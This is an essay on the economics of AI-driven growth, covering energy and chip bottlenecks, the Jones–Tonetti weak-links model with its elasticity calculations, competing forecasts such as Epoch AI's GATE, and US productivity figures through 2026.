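Robots already help with construction. In California, a robot called Maximo installed 100 megawatts of solar panels at one site, and Future Timeline (2026) reports that such robots double the speed of building a solar farm. But if installing the panels takes six months of a five-year project, doubling the speed saves three months. AI could help more with the grid studies, which are mostly calculation. It could also check applications so that fewer of them fail late, though local residents would still have the right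 to object to a power line.

Some companies have avoided the queue. In 2024 xAI got a large data centre in Memphis running in 122 days by moving into an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines on trailers. Neighbours complained about air pollution. This approach can work for a single site, but the supply of empty factories and spare turbines is limited.

China shows how much of the delay comes from rules and supply chains. It added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States, according to Moonshots. At those rates, China's capacity would double in about 5 years and America's in about 18. Much of China's new capacity is solar, which produces little at night, so its electricity use grew by only about 7 percent, enough to double in ten years. Still, Binder's forecast of a first doubling in four years looks less outlandish given that China has managed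 perhaps half that speed with ordinary workers.

Binder expects rules to delay an industrial explosion rather than stop it, because if one country bans automated factories, another will welcome them and get rich, and rivals will feel they have to follow. This may be right about factories, which can be built almost anywhere, but it is less convincing about a power grid such as Ohio's, which can't be moved to a country with looser rules. Competition could also take a long time to change local rules. France got most of its electricity from nuclear power by the 1980s, yet Germany still shut down its reactors.

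### Chips, mirrors and knowledge nobody has written down

Readers of Binder's series worried most about chips, because every robot needs them and a factory for advanced chips takes years to build. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could build more chip factories to make up for the delay. He admits that his tables might not show a shortage in one part of a broad industry.

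Epoch AI found that high-speed memory and the advanced packaging that joins a chip's pieces together limited AI chip production in 2025, while the main processors were easier to get. A table with one row for semiconductors can't show these differences.

The most advanced chips also depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and those machines depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. If one of the mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. In Noahpinion, Smith uses the mirrors as an example of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but can't fully explain. He argues that even Zeiss doesn't know exactly how it makes such good mirrors, because each employee has different tricks, often without noticing them. Smith says that if a blueprint could capture the method, Chinese hackers would have stolen it by now, and if a few former employees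 could explain it, somebody would have paid them millions to do so.

The argument is slightly oversimplified, since Zeiss also has measuring equipment that would be very hard to copy even with full instructions. But this kind of knowledge is common in industry. Smith's other example is refining rare earths, metals that are difficult to separate from each other. Chinese refiners spent four decades learning to do it cheaply, and American or Japanese firms can't match them quickly.

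Smith thinks AI could change this. A refinery could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. AI would combine the data and suggest small changes. Many would fail, but the refinery would keep the ones that worked and try again. The AI would need to take in far more detail than any manager could, but it wouldn't need a superhuman intellect. Firms that lag behind would catch up sooner, and the best ones might improve faster too.

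Recording of this kind has barely begun. DeepMind's latest robot model learned partly from a dataset with 5,000 hours of touch measurements, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). One factory worker does about that much handling in two and a half years.

The best direct evidence for Smith's idea comes from cooling systems, which already have plenty of sensors. DeepMind used AI to adjust the cooling in Google's data centres and reported in 2016 that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. A later version saved 9 percent at one commercial site and 13 percent at another. AI would get far fewer chances to test changes in a rare-earth plant. A cooling system responds to a new setting within minutes, but a rare-earth plant passes its metals through a long series of tanks and can take weeks to settle after a change.

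A study of a car plant suggests that factory knowledge may be easier to capture than Smith's mirrors imply. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) followed an American assembly plant as it began making new models. Defects per car fell by about 70 percent in the first eight weeks. When the plant added a second shift, the new workers started at roughly the quality the first shift had reached. Most of the learning had gone into the equipment and procedures, so newcomers could use it straight away. But managers have studied car assembly for a century, and polishing a mirror to within a few atoms is probably closer to a craft.

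The broadest factory evidence is less encouraging. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran and colleagues (2025) used Census data on manufacturers and found that AI adopters generally became less productive at first. Older firms lost the most, partly because they dropped management practices that had worked well. Earlier adopters tended to grow faster later on. The data end in 2021, before language models were of much use in factories, so today's tools may well do better, though they would still have to fit into plants' existing ways of working.

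## From fast industries to a fast economy

Even if AI transforms a few industries, the economy as a whole may grow only slightly faster. A machine that chopped vegetables in seconds would save a restaurant some wages, but the restaurant couldn't serve many more dinners without more cooks, waiters and tables. Making the machine even faster would add almost nothing.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the American economy. In its model, production consists of many tasks, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever costs less. Every task is essential, so the scarcest ones, the weak links, limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

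### The production function

Leaving out a factor for general productivity, the model calculates total output Y from the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The α's weight the tasks by importance. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, the economy can still produce output when a task stops. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and total output falls to zero when any task stops.

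The formula is easiest to read at σ = 0.5, where ρ is −1:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

Doubling the output of the first task halves the first term and leaves the others unchanged. The formula is the same as the one for speeding up a project, but with shares of income instead of shares of time.

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ.

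### What would unlimited software or food be worth?

Suppose AI made the output of one task unlimited while everything else stayed the same. The gain depends on σ and on s, the share of national income that goes to the task:

1. In a competitive market, a task's share of income equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. So the task accounts for s of the sum, and all the others account for 1 − s.
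2. An unlimited quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so the task's term disappears. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of what it was.
3. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the change in total output:

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US income, according to Jones and Tonetti. Farming is about 0.8 percent, but it is roughly a quarter of income in countries such as Tanzania and Pakistan. The last row covers half of everything that American workers earn, which is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for all the work that people do by thinking:

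| What becomes unlimited | Share of income | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US farming | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| US software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 8% |
| Farming in a poorer country | 25% | 13% | 33% | 216% |
| US thinking work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 406% |

So at σ = 0.5, unlimited software would make Americans only 2 percent richer, while unlimited food would make the poorer country a third richer. Fairly modest progress would bring much of that gain. Doubling the country's harvest would raise its income by 14 percent, and a tenfold harvest would raise it by 29 percent.

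The result depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.8, the poorer country's income would more than triple. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where one task became nearly free, and using a single value for every task is crude. At σ = 0.5, the same formula implies that halving American farm output would reduce national income by only 0.8 percent, which seems far too little for a country that couldn't import the difference.

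The formula also assumes that farmers keep farming after they are no longer needed to produce food. If they and their equipment could do the country's other work equally well, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ), and the gain at σ = 0.5 would be 78 percent instead of 33. Most workers in Tanzania are farmers, so moving them into other jobs could matter more than the extra food. But that requires schools, factories and cities, and it took today's rich countries generations. Tanzania could also export its surplus food, at least until world prices fell.

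### Why industries shrink as they get cheaper

When σ is below 1, people spend less on a product as it gets cheaper. At σ = 0.5, if the price of software falls to a quarter of what it was, people use about twice as much, so they spend about half as much on it. Software then makes up a smaller part of the economy, and its next improvement adds less to national income than the last one. Its total contribution can't exceed the 2 percent in the table, however fast it improves.

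An industry can improve quickly and still shrink as a share of the economy. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology has fallen from a peak of about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Farming has shrunk much more, from about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 to less than 2 percent now, although harvests are far larger.

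Meanwhile, work that is hard to speed up takes a growing share of spending. A nursery teacher looks after about as many children as one did fifty years ago, but the nursery has to pay her enough to keep her from leaving for an industry that has become more productive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It makes the economy's growth rate depend more and more on its slowest industries.

AI could be an exception for some time. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, so the income share of computers may well rise again. The share would keep rising only if AI took over new tasks faster than the old ones got cheaper.

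### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti studied how much machines taking over more tasks has contributed to past growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and more capital don't explain. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

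They then imagined that engineers had kept improving machines at the same rate, but firms had never given machines any task that people still did in 1950. Adding machines could have become a billion times faster, but clerks would still have typed every letter. Productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower. Most of the benefit of better machines therefore came from using them for more tasks.

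The exact figure depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.1, the loss is 57 percent; with σ at 0.5, it is 134 percent, meaning productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti also had no historical record of which tasks machines did in which year. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. Jones and Tonetti had earlier estimated that automation explained around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave that February.

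Farming is a partial exception. If automation had been frozen in 1950, farming would have lost only 28 percent of its productivity growth. One likely reason is that better seed raises the harvest whether a person or a machine sows it.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let research speed itself up. In this version of the model, new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, including tasks in research. The economy then produces more and can spend more on finding new ideas. They ran it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve:

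| | AI continues past trends | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long-run result | Incomes 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

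Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry means that something the model leaves out, such as energy or land, would limit income instead. Even in this extreme case, growth in 2040 is just below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei has suggested.

Growth in the very long run depends on the last few tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some jobs for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a confused dementia patient through the night. If machines can never do these jobs, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5 percent a year, based on introspection.

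Growth explodes if each turn of the research loop is bigger than the one before. Jones and Tonetti summarise this in a single number, which has to be above 1 for an explosion when the population is constant. It is about 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, so slightly more productive research would raise the slow one just above 1. Growth would still take a very long time to become dramatic, because each turn of the loop would be hardly bigger than the last.

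In a talk in May 2026, Jones said he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees with the optimists mostly about whether this will take 5 years or 30.

### Could AI remove the weak links sooner?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that an earlier version of the model has a single stock of ideas that improves work on every task, whereas companies choose what to research. If nursing becomes the scarcest and most expensive task, whoever invents a good nursing robot will get very rich, so money and talent should flow to the weak links.

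That is surely right to some extent. But for decades hospitals and nurseries have had strong reasons to save labour, and they still need about as many people as before. AI would add much more research, which would help most where the weak link is a problem researchers can solve. It would help less where the weak link is a preference, such as a parent's wish to have a person look after a toddler.

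Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, so that a task's output comes from three sources:

output of a task = work by machines + work by people + work by digital workers

The number of digital workers grows with investment, so it can grow faster than the number of people. Digital workers could relieve shortages in any job that someone can do on a computer. By themselves they would hardly help with physical jobs, which is why the last row of the first table shows a gain of only 19 to 50 percent at the lower values of σ. They could help much more with physical jobs by designing robots.

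His point about people and AI working on the same task may be more important. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, but an electrician can ask an AI why a circuit keeps tripping. If such help made people 2 percent better each year, instead of 0.5 percent, at the tasks only they can do, long-run growth would be four times as high even if machines never took over those tasks.

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects automation far sooner. It predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that σ hardly matters once people are no longer the weak links, and that growth then depends on things like energy. It also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

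The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots, which still fail at most household tasks. They would have to improve very quickly to be able to rewire an old house by 2030. AI has improved that quickly in mathematics, but a robot can practise on old wiring far fewer times than a model can practise on proofs. It seems possible that robots will do many factory jobs by the early 2030s, but that date seems optimistic for most work in homes and hospitals.

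### When research fields speed each other up

Diminishing returns in each field of research don't rule out an explosion, because a discovery in one field can raise productivity in others. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study these effects by modeling research as a network of fields.

As an invented example, suppose that doubling the research effort on AI software eventually makes the software about 1.5 times as efficient, which is 0.6 of a doubling. The same chips can then run 1.5 times as many AI researchers, whose work raises efficiency by another 0.36 of a doubling, which leads to another 0.22, and so on. Research effort grows by 2.5 doublings in total, counting the first, and then levels off.

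The number of AI researchers depends on how good the chips are multiplied by how good the software is. If chip research has the same diminishing returns as software research, each doubling of effort in both fields adds 0.6 of a doubling from software and 0.6 from chips, or 1.2 altogether. Each round is then bigger than the last, although neither field could have kept growing alone.

Weak links make this harder but don't rule it out. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model of this kind can produce explosive growth despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates making AI more efficient from extending what it can do, which standard models of AI progress combine. History since 1950 suggests that doing new tasks matters more.

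These models are more useful for judging whether growth can explode than for predicting when. In the example, better software could arrive in weeks, but better chips need new factories, so the second round might start years after the first.

### Does research matter more than ordinary work?

Most of these replies treat research as the main way AI would speed up the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They argue that AI will add more to the economy by automating ordinary jobs of every kind than by making discoveries.

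Part of their evidence is that little measured growth comes from research. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 percentage points of yearly productivity growth to private research and development. The United States spends about 3.5 percent of its income on research and more than half on paying workers. An AI that could do most jobs would in effect add workers to every industry. With enough new equipment for them, doubling the workforce would roughly double output without new inventions.

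They also doubt that AI could automate research long before other jobs. A biologist reads papers and thinks up hypotheses, but she also handles samples, fixes equipment and persuades colleagues to share data. By the time AI can do all of that, it can probably do most other jobs too.

The 0.2 figure probably understates how much research contributes to growth, because it leaves out government research and much of the benefit that one company's discoveries bring to others. But even if AI made private research contribute ten times as much, growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points. That would be the biggest change in American growth in generations, but still far short of a century of growth in a decade.

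Erdil and Barnett therefore seem right about national income over the next ten or twenty years. Their case is weaker for medicine, where a billion extra workers with today's knowledge could not cure Alzheimer's disease. Their argument also means that the fastest growth cannot come until AI can do physical work, because so many ordinary jobs involve it.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models such broad automation. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which together determine what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers do them. The extra output pays for more investment. The main result is that this loop can make growth accelerate as AI takes over more tasks, even with bottlenecks and a high cost of building data centres and factories quickly. The model gives no single forecast, because users can choose their own values for inputs such as σ and the computing power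 needed for full automation.

Several other assumptions affect the result:

| Assumption in GATE | Likely effect on growth in the model |
|---|---|
| More computing power reliably automates more tasks | Too high, if missing data or slow robots hold AI back |
| One planner invests for everybody's benefit and, in the basic version, knows what the investment will achieve | Too high, because real companies have to guess |
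| Displaced workers either all move to other tasks or all stop working | Too high or too low, depending on the choice |
| No technical progress outside AI | Too low |

The first assumption, about how quickly machines take over tasks, is the most important. In Jones and Tonetti's model, that speed depends on the past pace of automation. In GATE, it depends on the amount of computing power, which has been growing far faster than automation ever has. Much of the gap between slow and fast forecasts comes from this choice. Computing power is probably the better guide for office work, while the past pace of automation is probably better for manual work, at least until robots improve.

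### What the productivity figures show

If AI were already speeding up the whole economy, output per hour of work should be rising unusually fast. The official American figures cover businesses outside farming. Most of the ones here come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and those for 2024 and 2025 from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*:

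| Period | Growth in output per hour, yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, by 0.7 percentage points a year. Over nearly seven years, that adds up to about 5 percent more output per hour. AI can't explain all of the speedup, because the period began three years before ChatGPT was released. Growth at this rate isn't unusual. Productivity rose by about 3 percent a year in the decade after 1995, as companies adopted computers and the internet.

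The 3.6 percent is a preliminary figure for one quarter, and such figures vary a lot. The whole year came to 2.1 percent, as did the second quarter, so the two quarters before that must have averaged only about 1.4 percent. The third-quarter figure may be revised up, because it came out before the government raised its estimate of economic growth in that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026).

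Much of that upward revision came from spending related to AI. Business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 percent. But a new data centre counts towards national output while people are building it, whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive. The boom is therefore better evidence of how much companies expect from AI than of what AI has delivered.

The full-year figures are much closer to the 2.0 percent at the start of Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation than to the 4.2 percent in the fast one. The comparison is rough because the simulations track income per person and these figures track output per hour. Growth was also slower in the latest year than in 2024, although AI became far more capable in between.

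The figures are good evidence against an economy-wide explosion in 2026, but weak evidence about how much AI has achieved in any one industry. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited software would add only 2 percent to national income. Spread over five years, that is 0.4 points a year, which would be easy to miss in figures that move by more than a point between quarters. Many firms have also barely started to reorganise around AI.

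Workers' share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This would be expected if machines were taking over tasks faster than they were getting cheaper. But the share had already been falling for about two decades, so AI can explain at most part of the recent decline.

### What national income leaves out

National income measures what people pay for things, which can be far less than those things are worth to them. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a frightening medical letter may gain a lot, but the conversation adds almost nothing to national income. In a survey published in 2019, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up search engines for a year. The median answer was about $17,500. People tend to name high figures when they don't have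 to follow through, but even a tenth of that would be far more than they pay for search engines.

An average also doesn't show who gains. In the country with unlimited food, national income rises by a third at σ = 0.5, but the price of food falls to zero. City families would be much better off, while farmers with nothing else to sell would lose their income unless they found other work or the government shared some of the gain with them.

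Health is probably the biggest omission. Jones values preventing one death at $10 million, a typical figure in American policy, based on how much people will pay to reduce small risks. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. If AI helped prevent 95 percent of those deaths, as Amodei thinks possible, the benefit would be worth about $5.7 trillion a year, or nearly a fifth of US national income. Many cancer patients are old and have fewer years to gain, so half that value might be fairer. National income would include hardly any of this benefit, and spending on cancer care would fall if a cheap pill replaced a $100,000 course of treatment.
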